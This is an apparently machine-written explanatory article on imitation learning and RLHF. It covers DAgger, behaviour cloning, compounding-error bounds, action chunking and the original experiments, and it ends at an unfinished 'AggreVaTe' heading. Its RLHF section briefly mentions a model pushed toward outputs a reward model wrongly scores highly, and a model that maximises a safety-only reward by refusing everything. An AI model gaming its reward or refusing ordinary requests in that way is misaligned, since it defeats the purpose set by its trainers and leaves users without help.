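# Learning from an expert who cannot give feedback online: DAgger, its substitutes, and Gibbs-sampling methods for RLHF

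## What does it mean to ask an expert online or offline?

Imitation learning trains a program to do a task by having it copy an expert. Nobody has to write down a score for the program to maximise, which helps with tasks that people can do but cannot easily specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example. A related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Companies have used it to build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

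Both methods need feedback from an expert, which can be offline or online. Offline feedback is recorded before training starts, and the learner gets no more after that. With online feedback, the expert answers new questions during training, including questions about what the learner has just done.

The distinction matters because a learner that acts on its own soon reaches situations missing from the expert's recorded demonstrations. Recordings of a careful driver, for instance, contain very little about how to steer back from the edge of the road. An online expert can tell the learner what to do there. Much of the research in this field concerns how to learn when no expert is available to ask.

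### A coding agent with fifty turns

A language model that fixes bugs in a software project starts from a bug report and works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as a file search, an edit or a test run. The computer then runs the command and returns the output. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual terms for this kind of program. The state is all the information the model has when it acts: the bug report, its earlier turns and the outputs so far. The action is the text of the next turn. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and here the policy is the language model. The run ends when the model submits its fix or runs out of turns, and tests then determine whether the fix works.

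The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one task. Let H be 50 here, which is realistic given that the longest tasks of this type take about 80 turns, according to *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

The agent's own mistakes become part of its state. If it settles on the wrong file in turn 3, that guess is still in the history at turn 30, and the agent conditions every later decision on it. In one run that Lauffer and colleagues published, a small model spent its first 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The researchers then passed the same history to a stronger model, which found the bug, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the task.

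The stronger model is the expert in that story. An expert is whoever or whatever supplies the feedback, so it could also be a human pilot or a planning program. It need not be perfect, because the usual theory measures the learner against the expert, however good or bad that expert is.

### An action or a comparison

Suppose an agent fixing a bug has just opened the wrong file. An expert might look at the state and name an action, such as "search for the function named in the error message." Or the expert might read two complete attempts at the fix and say that the second is better, which is a comparison. Imitation learning uses actions and RLHF mostly uses comparisons, and the two carry quite different information.

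An expert's action shows the learner what to do in that state, in a form it can copy directly, but not how bad the alternatives were. The label is the same whether the learner's own choice differed harmlessly in style or would have deleted the project. Supplying actions also demands a lot of the expert. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that a demonstrator has to know how to perform the task, and that a learner that only imitates cannot go far beyond the demonstrator's level.

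People can compare two results as long as they can judge them, even if they couldn't produce either one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot with a very non-human body. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The simulated robots and game-playing agents learned from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

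However, each answer contains very little information. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person supplies only a few hundred bits an hour this way. The comparison does not show at which turn the worse attempt went wrong or what the agent should have done there, and both attempts may be bad.

Demonstrations and comparisons can make up for each other's gaps. Ibarz and colleagues combined them on nine Atari games and beat pure imitation in most. Comparisons alone produced no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that needs long and exact exploration. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Most of the comparisons came from a program that read the true game score, so human annotators would probably have done somewhat worse.

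### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to learn from actions is behaviour cloning. Record the expert doing the task, cut each recording into pairs of a state s and the expert's action a, and fit a policy π that predicts the action from the state. In its most common form the training maximises

Σ log π(a | s)

over all the recorded pairs. For the coding agent, a stronger model solves a few thousand bugs, and the training raises the probability that the student assigns to each token, or word fragment, that the stronger model wrote. People who work on language models call this supervised fine-tuning.

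Every state in such a data set comes from the expert's own runs. DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) instead queries the expert about the states that the learner reaches.

### RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard recipe for RLHF, which comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The recipe begins with behaviour cloning. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to some 13,000 training prompts, and supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations turned the language model GPT-3 into a first assistant. This starting model is the reference policy, π0.

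Next came the comparisons. On about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team used the pairs to fit a reward model: a network that takes a prompt x and a response a and returns a single number r(x, a). To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everybody uses the Bradley-Terry model:

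P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = exp(r(x, a₁)) / (exp(r(x, a₁)) + exp(r(x, a₂)))

The probability that people prefer one response to the other depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that people choose the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Fitting the reward model means choosing the r that makes the choices people made most probable. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

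The formula only approximates how people choose. It implies that the error rate approaches zero when one response is far better, but a tired annotator can click the wrong button even on an obvious case. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random. The data also come from multiple annotators rather than a single expert, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

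In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from π0. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write the goal as maximising

J(π) = average reward − η · KL(π ‖ π0)

where both terms are averages over prompts. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it here, draw a response from the trained model, work out how many times likelier that response is under the trained model than under π0, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. Two identical models give 0. A response that the trained model produces a hundred times as often as π0 contributes about 4.6. The KL coefficient η sets the price: at η = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, that response must bring 0.46 more reward to be worth the departure.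 The policy that strikes this balance exactly is the Gibbs policy.

Without the penalty, training would push the model towards outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Even an accurate reward can lead to bad behaviour if it is too narrow. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety alone, which a model can maximise by refusing to answer anything.

InstructGPT treats a whole response as one action. The state is the prompt, and the episode ends once the model has responded and received a reward, so H is 1 at this level. The coding agent's 50 linked decisions have a counterpart here only if each token counts as a decision. The method still worked well. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

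### How much access the learner has

"Online" and "offline" are the two ends of a range. Four cases cover most of the methods in use.

| Access | When the expert gives actions | When the expert gives comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on any state the learner reaches | A pilot supplies the right steering for every moment of a drone's own flight | People compare responses from each new version of the model |
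| A limited number of answers | A driver takes the wheel only when the car gets into trouble | People compare a fixed number of new pairs |
| A model in the expert's place | A stronger coding model writes the turn it would have taken | A reward model or another language model selects the better response |
| Recordings only | Past runs by the expert | A fixed file of past comparisons |

Real projects mix online and offline feedback. According to Xiong and colleagues, the teams behind Claude and LLaMA 2 typically gave crowdworkers a new model about once a week and collected new comparisons, while the LLaMA 2 team also used a large offline dataset throughout. Using a model as a substitute for the expert can also limit which training methods are possible. On-policy distillation trains a student on its own outputs, with a teacher scoring each token, and Li and colleagues note that this requires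 the teacher's token probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models often return only the text.

"Offline" means different things in imitation learning and RLHF. In imitation learning, as Foster and colleagues define it, an offline learner has only the expert's recorded runs. In RLHF, Xiong and colleagues call training offline if it makes no further requests for human judgement. The model can still generate any number of new responses, and a reward model can score them. These scores are pseudo-labels, and they are only as good as the reward model that produces them. A language model trained "offline" may therefore have learned mostly from its own new output. The final step of InstructGPT worked this way, using 31,000 prompts without human labels. The InstructGPT project as a whole was not purely offline, since the team collected some of its comparisons on responses from the later,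 reinforcement-trained models.

### Why the expert is so often missing

The most obvious reason an expert may be unable to give feedback online is the time it would take. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues rejected having a person score all of it as prohibitively expensive. For robots, the demand on experts can be even greater. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) criticises earlier methods because one person has to watch each robot continuously, so every additional robot needs another expert.

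Asking an expert online can also be dangerous, because a half-trained policy has to drive before anyone can see where it goes wrong. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained a real car to weave between parked vehicles, but the parked vehicles were simulated and a safety driver sat in the car throughout.

People are bad at naming the right action when they are not in control. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues met this problem while teaching a small drone to fly between trees (*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, 2012). The drone steered itself, and a pilot moved a joystick to show what it should have done. Because the joystick did not control the drone, the pilot could not see the effect of a command and often turned too hard. The pilot also responded late whenever the drone did something unexpected. The team added a line on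 the screen to show where each command would have led, and let the pilot label the flight afterwards from video slowed to a third of normal speed. This delayed feedback is still online because the pilot is labelling the learner's own flight. For safety, the pilot could also take over before a crash, so the data lacked some of the situations the drone most needed to learn about.

Kelly and colleagues argue that sharing control does not solve the problem, because a person who trades control back and forth with a machine feels a lag in the controls and starts to overcorrect. In their simulated driving tests, policies trained with DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner did more of the driving. They suspected that the labels were getting worse but did not measure this.

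*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct evidence. In its pilot study, ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, both by steering it themselves and by correcting its own attempts afterward. With 60 runs of training data, the robots that learned from steering succeeded 60% of the time, and those that learned from corrections 40%. The study was small and covered only one task. Bad labels may not explain the whole gap, because the robot's failed attempts also led into awkward positions that are harder to learn from. Still, the corrections were often inconsistent, which fits the drone pilots' experience.

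A coding agent avoids some of this. Its work can wait while the expert thinks, and a mistake in a sealed test environment hurts nobody. But a programmer must read the first 29 turns before choosing the right thirtieth. Li and colleagues trained on 2,338 tasks. At 50 turns each, labelling every turn once would take up to 116,900 answers, and DAgger-style training needs new labels as the learner changes. Li and colleagues used a stronger model as the expert.

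## Why do small copying errors grow over a long task?

Asking an expert for 100,000 answers makes sense only if copying from recordings can go badly wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's own states, meaning the share of those states in which it picks a different action from the expert. Suppose that each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Then over H decisions

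learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + H²ε

One mistake can lead the learner to unfamiliar states, where another mistake is more likely. This is called compounding error, and it comes from covariate shift, the difference between the recorded states and those the learner reaches itself. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected extra cost over H steps with error rate ε would be about Hε. Compounding can raise it to about H²ε. For an agent with 50 turns and an error rate of 0.1%, that is an increase from 0.05 to 2.5.

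### Deriving the bound

The proof follows the learner up to its first mistake. Let ε₁, …, ε_H be the learner's error rates at steps 1 through H, measured on the expert's runs. Their average is ε, so they add up to Hε.

1. Start the expert and the learner in the same state, with the same luck. Until the learner makes a mistake, both pass through identical states. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
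2. After a mistake at step t, assume the worst, which is that the learner never recovers. There are H − t + 1 steps left, counting the current one, and each costs at most 1 more than it would have cost the expert.
3. Multiply and add. The expected extra cost is at most Σ ε_t (H − t + 1). No bracket exceeds H, so the sum is at most H · Σ ε_t = H · Hε = H²ε.

If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, the sum in step 3 is εH(H + 1)/2, or about half the bound of H²ε. The sum reaches the full bound only if the learner makes all its mistakes at the start.

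Such a case needs only three states, which are a fork, a good road to the left and a bad road to the right. The wrong turn carries a penalty of 1, as does each further step on the bad road, while the good road carries none. The bad road has exits, but the expert always turns left, so no recording shows how to take one, and the learner drives past them all. Suppose H is 50, and the learner turns right 5% of the time but copies the expert perfectly on the good road. The fork is only one of the 50 states in each recording, so ε is 0.05/50, or 0.1%. The expected total penalty is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which equals H²ε. This learner would match the expert's action 99.9% of the time on held-out recordings, but fail completely in one run in twenty.

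### A sequence of a hundred outputs

Kääriäinen published another example in 2006, about predicting a sequence, and Ross and colleagues give its formula in a footnote to the DAgger paper. The learner trains on predicting each output from the correct previous output, and it errs with probability ε. When it runs alone, it has to use its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes is then

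H/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε)

This count arises when the task is to output a string of zeros and ones in which each correct output is the opposite of the one before. If the learner slips once, it goes on alternating, but every output is wrong until it slips again. The output at step t is wrong if the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Summing this over all steps gives the formula.

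With ε = 0.01, the chance of a wrong output is 1% at step 1, 9% at step 10, 32% at step 50 and 43% at step 100. Over 100 steps the learner makes about 28.7 mistakes, compared with 1 if errors did not compound.

The bound H²ε is 100 here, more than three times the expected number of mistakes. The learner slips often enough that some slips cancel out, and it can never do worse than a coin toss on average. The quadratic growth is clearer when slips are rarer. At ε = 0.0001, doubling the length from 100 to 200 raises the expected number of mistakes from 0.50 to 1.98, almost fourfold.

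### What the theorem leaves open

H²ε is a worst case. Many mistakes do little harm, and a learner may recover on its own. If it always returns within five steps to where the expert would have been, each mistake adds at most 5 to the total cost, so the extra cost is at most 5Hε. For the 50-turn agent, this lowers the bound from 2.5 to 0.25. The H²ε bound is also uninformative once it reaches H, since no run can have a total cost above H. At 50 turns, this already happens at an error rate of 2%.

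A more important limit is that the theorem takes the error rate ε as given and does not give the number of recordings needed to reach it. It also leaves open whether another offline method could find a better policy from the same recordings. The learner at the fork shows that a policy with a low error rate can have a high cost, but another method might not choose that policy. Foster and colleagues found that fitting the log-probability of the expert's actions, as supervised fine-tuning does, can eliminate the penalty for long tasks under some conditions.

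### When actions are continuous

The proof above assumes that an action either matches the expert's or does not, as with a coding agent's tokens. A robot's steering angle will practically never equal the expert's exactly, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless, even if the learner is very close. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures error as a distance, and finds that this error can grow exponentially with H.

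This result holds under conditions that look easy. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so a small change in the state changes its action only a little. The demonstrations contain no noise. The system is stable, so the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The main difficulty is that the learner does not know how the system responds to actions (its dynamics) and cannot experiment to find out.

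Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of such problems in which a learner can copy the expert closely on the expert's own states, and more closely with more demonstrations. A "simple" policy chooses its action smoothly from the current state alone, with any randomness distributed the same way in every state. If the learner must return a simple policy, then on at least one problem in the family its error when acting is at least 1.05^H times its copying error, up to a constant and a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result covers any algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning that knows the true costs.

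The proof confronts the learner with two systems that it cannot tell apart. In both, the state has two coordinates. The demonstrations show how the expert reacts to the second coordinate, but say nothing about how it would react to an error in the first. Copying the expert settles everything except one number, a, which is the strength of the learner's reaction to an error in the first coordinate. For one setting of the construction, the arithmetic runs as follows:

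- In system A, each step multiplies the error by 1.5 + a. The expert there uses a = −1.5, which removes the error at once.
- In system B, each step multiplies it by a − 0.875. The expert there uses a = 0.875, which also removes it at once.
- Either expert's reaction in the other system makes the error 2.375 times larger at every step.
- The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the error about 1.19 times larger per step in both systems. An error of one thousandth reaches 1 in about 40 steps.

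Both systems settle down if left alone, so the errors grow because of how the imperfect copy acts on them. A learner that did nothing would be safe, but it would not be copying the expert. In system A, copying the expert's reaction to the second coordinate cancels the interaction between the coordinates that kept the uncontrolled system stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran standard methods on the stable system from their proof. As training went on, the learned policies' error on held-out demonstrations fell, but they performed worse when run on the system. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the long run. The system was designed to be hard, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it affects real robots.

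If the system is unstable without control, even though the expert can stabilize it, the factor by which errors grow over H steps becomes 2^H for every kind of policy, including one that remembers the whole run. At that rate, an error of one thousandth reaches the maximum in about ten steps. This result requires a state with enough dimensions, but the number required grows only with the logarithm of H.

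### Changing the policy

In the stable case, a more complex policy can avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system in which the learner does not know the sign of the response. The learner can try one correction on odd steps and the opposite correction on even steps, which removes the error by the third step. It can also remember how the system responded to its first action and infer the sign.

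Robot builders mostly use action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out before the policy observes the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that in a stable system, long enough chunks keep the error when acting within a constant multiple of the copying error, however long the task. Even fairly short chunks can be long enough. The learner cannot react to its own mistakes during a chunk, so the system's natural stability has time to shrink them. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller steers them towards the position the policy outputs.

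*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the benefit of chunking to its use of older observations. The team tested "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot observed some steps earlier. Fewer errors had built up by then, so the older observation looks more like the training data. In their theoretical setting, with smooth dynamics, error over a task of H steps can grow like 2^H for a one-step policy, which acts on the current state. They prove an upper limit of (k + 1)^(H/k) for policies that use either chunks or delays of k steps. If the robot moves exactly to the position the policy commands, the growth drops to about H² for the one-step policy and H²/k for the chunked and delayed policies.

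Their success rates on simulated robot tasks, in per cent, show that delay is not the whole story either:

| Tasks | One action from the current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household-style tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovers only half of the gain from chunking. Picking a random delay at each step recovers most of it. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy also works like a group of different predictors whose errors partly cancel.

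Part of the gain from executing several actions in a row has a cause other than compounding errors. People pause before they change direction, for example when gripping a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the current state cannot tell how long the pause has lasted. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) separates the two causes by varying the expert and the amount of data. Compounding errors strongly affected the best number of actions to execute only with the smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations. With more than 200, whether the expert's actions depended on the current state alone mattered much more. The theorems about exponential error growth therefore describe a real danger, but they probably explain less of what goes wrong in ordinary robot training than the size of their bounds suggests.

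Converting continuous actions into tokens makes it possible again to match the expert's choices, but does not by itself stop errors from growing. Each token stands for a rounded action, and the rounding errors can build up too. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that these errors can grow without limit when stability is not strong enough.

### Changing the data

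For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows roughly in proportion to H, even if the system would be unstable without the expert. Such demonstrations include small deviations and the expert's response to them, which the demonstrations of the two confusable systems lacked.

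Zhang and colleagues create this spread on purpose. They add a little random noise to each of the expert's actions before the system carries it out, but they record the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the next recorded action shows how to bring it back. They mix these runs with clean ones, because a learner trained only on noisy runs has too little data on the path it should follow. Their proof requires that the system is smooth and that the expert can stabilize it.

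Noise injection needs no runs by the learner and no further questions to the expert. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, enough noise did about as well as methods that return to the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than plain noise because the half-trained policy's runs were poor. However, the expert must be present when the noise is added, so the method can't be applied to existing recordings.

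## How does DAgger use the expert's answers?

Adding noise to demonstrations shows a learner how to recover from random nudges, which may not resemble its own mistakes. Training on the states the learner actually reaches would be better, but those states depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the training data. Ross and Bagnell proposed two ways to handle this circular dependence in their 2010 paper, forward training and SMILe, and the flaws of both led to DAgger.

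### Forward training and SMILe

Forward training learns a separate policy for each step of the task. The first policy copies the expert's first action. To train the policy for step k, the learner runs the k − 1 policies it already has, then the expert takes over, and the expert's next action becomes training data for the new policy. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of states it will meet when the learner acts alone. If an early policy makes a mistake, the later ones learn how the expert recovers from it.

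For the coding agent, this would mean training 50 language models one after another. Training could not stop early, because an agent with 30 policies would have none for turn 31. In the racing game that Ross and colleagues used to test DAgger, a lap takes about 1,000 decisions. Bagnell (2015) adds in *An Invitation to Imitation* that so many policies should be unnecessary if the effects of a mistake fade long before the task ends.

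SMILe (stochastic mixing iterative learning) does not need a separate policy for every step. At first, the expert makes all the decisions. In round n, the current mixture of expert and learned policies performs the task, and a new policy trains on the expert's actions in the states the mixture reaches. The new policy then takes over a share α(1 − α)^(n−1) of all decisions from the expert, leaving the expert with (1 − α)^n. After the last round, the expert drops out, and the learned policies split its remaining share in proportion to the shares they already have.

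The final controller picks one of these policies at random at every step, and some are much worse than others. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the settings in the DAgger experiments, the first policy makes 11% of the decisions and the twentieth makes 1.5%, although the first was trained only on states the expert visited. The theory also requires very slow mixing, with α of order 1/H² and about H² log H rounds, which is nearly 10,000 rounds for H = 50 turns, ignoring constants.

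### The DAgger loop

DAgger (dataset aggregation) produces a single policy for the whole task. Training starts with an empty data set D and an arbitrary first learner. Round i then goes as follows:

1. Form a mixed policy, πᵢ, that takes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise.
2. Run πᵢ on the task and save every state it visits.
3. Get the expert's action for each of those states.
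4. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to D.
5. Train the next learner on all of D.

After N rounds, run all the learners again and keep the one that best matches the expert in the states it reaches.

Normally β₁ is 1, so the first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on and the learner makes every decision. A more gradual version sets βᵢ = p^(i−1). With p = 0.5, the expert's share halves each round. Early help from the expert can be useful because a policy with little training reaches states that later policies never will. The theory only requires the average of the βᵢ to approach 0 as the number of rounds grows.

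Step 3 separates DAgger from behaviour cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job in this step as deciding whether the learner's action was right and, if not, what it should have been. Suppose the coding agent edits the wrong file in turn 3. The expert reads the history and writes a turn 4 that would undo the damage. The computer still carries out the agent's own turn 4, but the expert's version goes into D, so the next agent trains on an example of how to recover from this mistake.

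Retraining on all of D, not just the latest round, keeps the learner from forgetting situations it has already mastered. But states that early policies reached by mistake also stay in the data. Laskey and colleagues point out that every example counts equally, even if the current policy is unlikely to visit its state again.

The learner does not always improve from one round to the next, so the last step compares the policies from every round. When Ross and colleagues trained their drone in dense forest, it flew slightly worse after the second round and much better after the third. Bagnell finds that in practice the last policy is usually good enough.

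### Follow-the-Leader and "no regret"

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. DAgger breaks this assumption because the states in each round depend on what the learner did in earlier rounds. Its guarantee instead comes from online learning theory, which studies decisions made in rounds when the losses can change in any way, even if an adversary chooses them.

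In each round, the learner commits to a policy, then finds out the loss function for that round and pays its own loss. Regret compares what it paid with what the best single policy would have paid, chosen with hindsight:

average regret = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π)

An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret goes to 0 as N grows. The learner's loss may still be large, but in the long run no fixed policy would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same rounds.

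The simplest strategy is Follow-the-Leader, which in every round plays the choice that would have had the lowest total loss so far. In a game from the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance to the true answer. Under Follow-the-Leader, the learner guesses the average of all past answers, which changes less and less as answers accumulate. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) bounds the total regret after N rounds by (2L²/c)(1 + ln N), where L is the steepest slope of the loss and c is its minimum curvature. Both are 2 in this game, so the average regret is at most about 0.22 after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 1,000.

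The curvature is essential because with linear losses the regret of Follow-the-Leader can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes. For example, suppose the learner chooses x between −1 and 1, and the losses are x/2, −x, x, −x, and so on. After the first round the leader is −1, which gives a loss of 1 in the second round. The leader is then +1, which gives a loss of 1 in the third. This alternation continues, so the learner's loss is 1 in every round after the first, while a player who always chose 0 would have no loss.

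DAgger is Follow-the-Leader with a particular loss. In round i, the loss of any policy is its average disagreement with the expert over the states that πᵢ visited. Training on all of D picks the policy with the lowest total so far. Now let ε_N be the disagreement of the best single policy on the pooled data, and γ_N the average regret. The best of the N learners does at least as well as their average, so

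best learner's disagreement in its own states ≤ ε_N + γ_N

plus a small term for the rounds in which the expert shared control. With enough curvature γ_N shrinks roughly like 1/N. A number of rounds proportional to H, up to logarithms, then leaves only a constant amount of extra disagreement over the whole task.

Bagnell interprets the result to mean that either the pooled data become too hard for any policy in the class to fit, or one of the learners imitates the expert well while acting on its own. The guarantee does not prevent the first outcome.

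The guarantee also does not formally cover most current learners. Bagnell lists kernel machines, Gaussian processes and linear predictors as the cases with proofs. A neural network's loss lacks the required curvature in its weights, although he judges that DAgger works remarkably well without it. Foster and colleagues analysed a variant that needs no curvature. It averages all the policies in a finite class, weighting each by the probability it gave to the expert's past answers. Its regret depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, but averaging over every possible setting of a large network's weights is infeasible.

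### From matching the expert to doing the task

A learner that rarely disagrees with the expert may still do badly if one disagreement is a disaster. The recoverability, μ (Ross and colleagues write u in the DAgger paper), measures how much harm one disagreement can do. It is the most that a single wrong action, in any state, can add to the total cost when the expert finishes the task afterwards, compared with the expert acting throughout. μ does not depend on the learner's own ability to recover.

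The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let J_t be the expected total cost when the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. J₀ is the expert's cost and J_H is the learner's.

1. Write the gap as a sum of small changes: J_H − J₀ = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_H − J_{H−1}). All the terms in between cancel.
2. Look at one change, J_t − J_{t−1}. In both cases the learner makes the first t − 1 decisions and the expert makes everything after step t. Only decision t differs.
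3. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the state it has reached at step t. If they agree, the cost is the same. If not, it rises by at most μ. So J_t − J_{t−1} ≤ μ ε_t.
4. Add up all H steps. With ε as the average of the ε_t,

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + μHε

The bound for behaviour cloning was H²ε, so μ has replaced one H. Also, ε is now the error rate on the states that the learner visits. DAgger can make this ε small because it trains on those states.

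For the 50-turn agent with an error rate of 0.1%, the bound depends on μ as follows:

| μ | Largest extra cost (μHε) | Compared with H²ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 100% |

At μ = H the gain disappears. DAgger may do even worse than the table shows, because the learner's states are often harder to label and learn than the expert's, which raises ε.

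The fork in the road shows both extremes. The learner turns onto the bad road in 5% of runs, and each step there costs 1. Suppose an expert on the bad road would leave on the very next step. A wrong turn then costs 2 in total, so μ is 2. DAgger collects the expert's answers on the bad road, the learner copies the exit, and the expected cost falls from 2.5 to 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If the bad road had no exits, μ would be 50. The expert's answers there would be useless, and the expected cost would stay at 2.5 unless the learner made fewer wrong turns.

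Foster and colleagues express the same trade-off in terms of data. For a deterministic expert whose policy is in the learner's class, they bound DAgger's shortfall by a constant times μH log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of runs. Under this bound, going from 50 turns to 100 doubles the runs needed for a given accuracy if μ stays fixed, and quadruples them if μ grows in proportion to H.

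### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. They chose a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. When it falls, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. The kart moved at a fixed speed while a linear controller set the steering five times a second from an image of the screen shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. A human player supplied the correct steering. Each method ran for 20 rounds, with one lap of new data per round, or about 1,000 examples.

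Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of training data, because the expert's laps were so similar. According to Bagnell, it fell off the track three or four times a lap. SMILe still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Bagnell also rules out an overly simple controller and overfitting as explanations for cloning's failure. A linear controller was good enough for the task, and the error on held-out data was close to the training error.

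In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner used 27,152 yes-or-no features of the screen and recent play to choose which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 examples. The score was the average distance covered on random stages about 4,250 units long.

Here the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do when standing right next to one. DAgger learned to get free and covered 2,980 units when the learner took full control after the first round. When the expert's share halved each round, it covered 3,030, perhaps because the expert freed Mario in early rounds, which made the data more varied. With p = 0.9, learning was much slower, and the score was still rising after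 20 rounds. DAgger beat SMILe and every setting of SEARN, an earlier method that also mixes old policies with new ones.

The last test was handwriting recognition, on about 6,600 words with 52,000 characters. The program read each word from left to right and used its guess for one letter to help predict the next. The "expert" was the correct transcription, so its answers were already available.

| Training method | Characters correct |
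|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| With the previous letter, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the program's own previous guess | 85.5% |

Using the previous letter as input raised accuracy by 1.6 points when the program trained on correct previous letters, and by 3.5 points when it trained on its own guesses. The gain is smaller than in the games, which makes sense because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

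Every method in these comparisons had the same amount of data, so the results are good evidence that the choice of states matters. But Foster and colleagues point out that the early DAgger studies trained with losses other than the log-probability loss used in supervised fine-tuning, and did not test how much of the gap came from the choice of loss.

The later drone flights show that the method works outside simulation. Indoors, the pilot had to step in during early rounds but never after the third, across 11 arrangements of fake trees. In dense forest, the final controller flew about 40 metres between failures of any kind, compared with about 80 for the human pilot. Many failures happened because the camera had a narrow view. The drone would dodge one tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding another. The team did not compare DAgger with an equal amount of extra demonstration,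 so the flights do not isolate the value of the expert's answers.

### AggreVaTe

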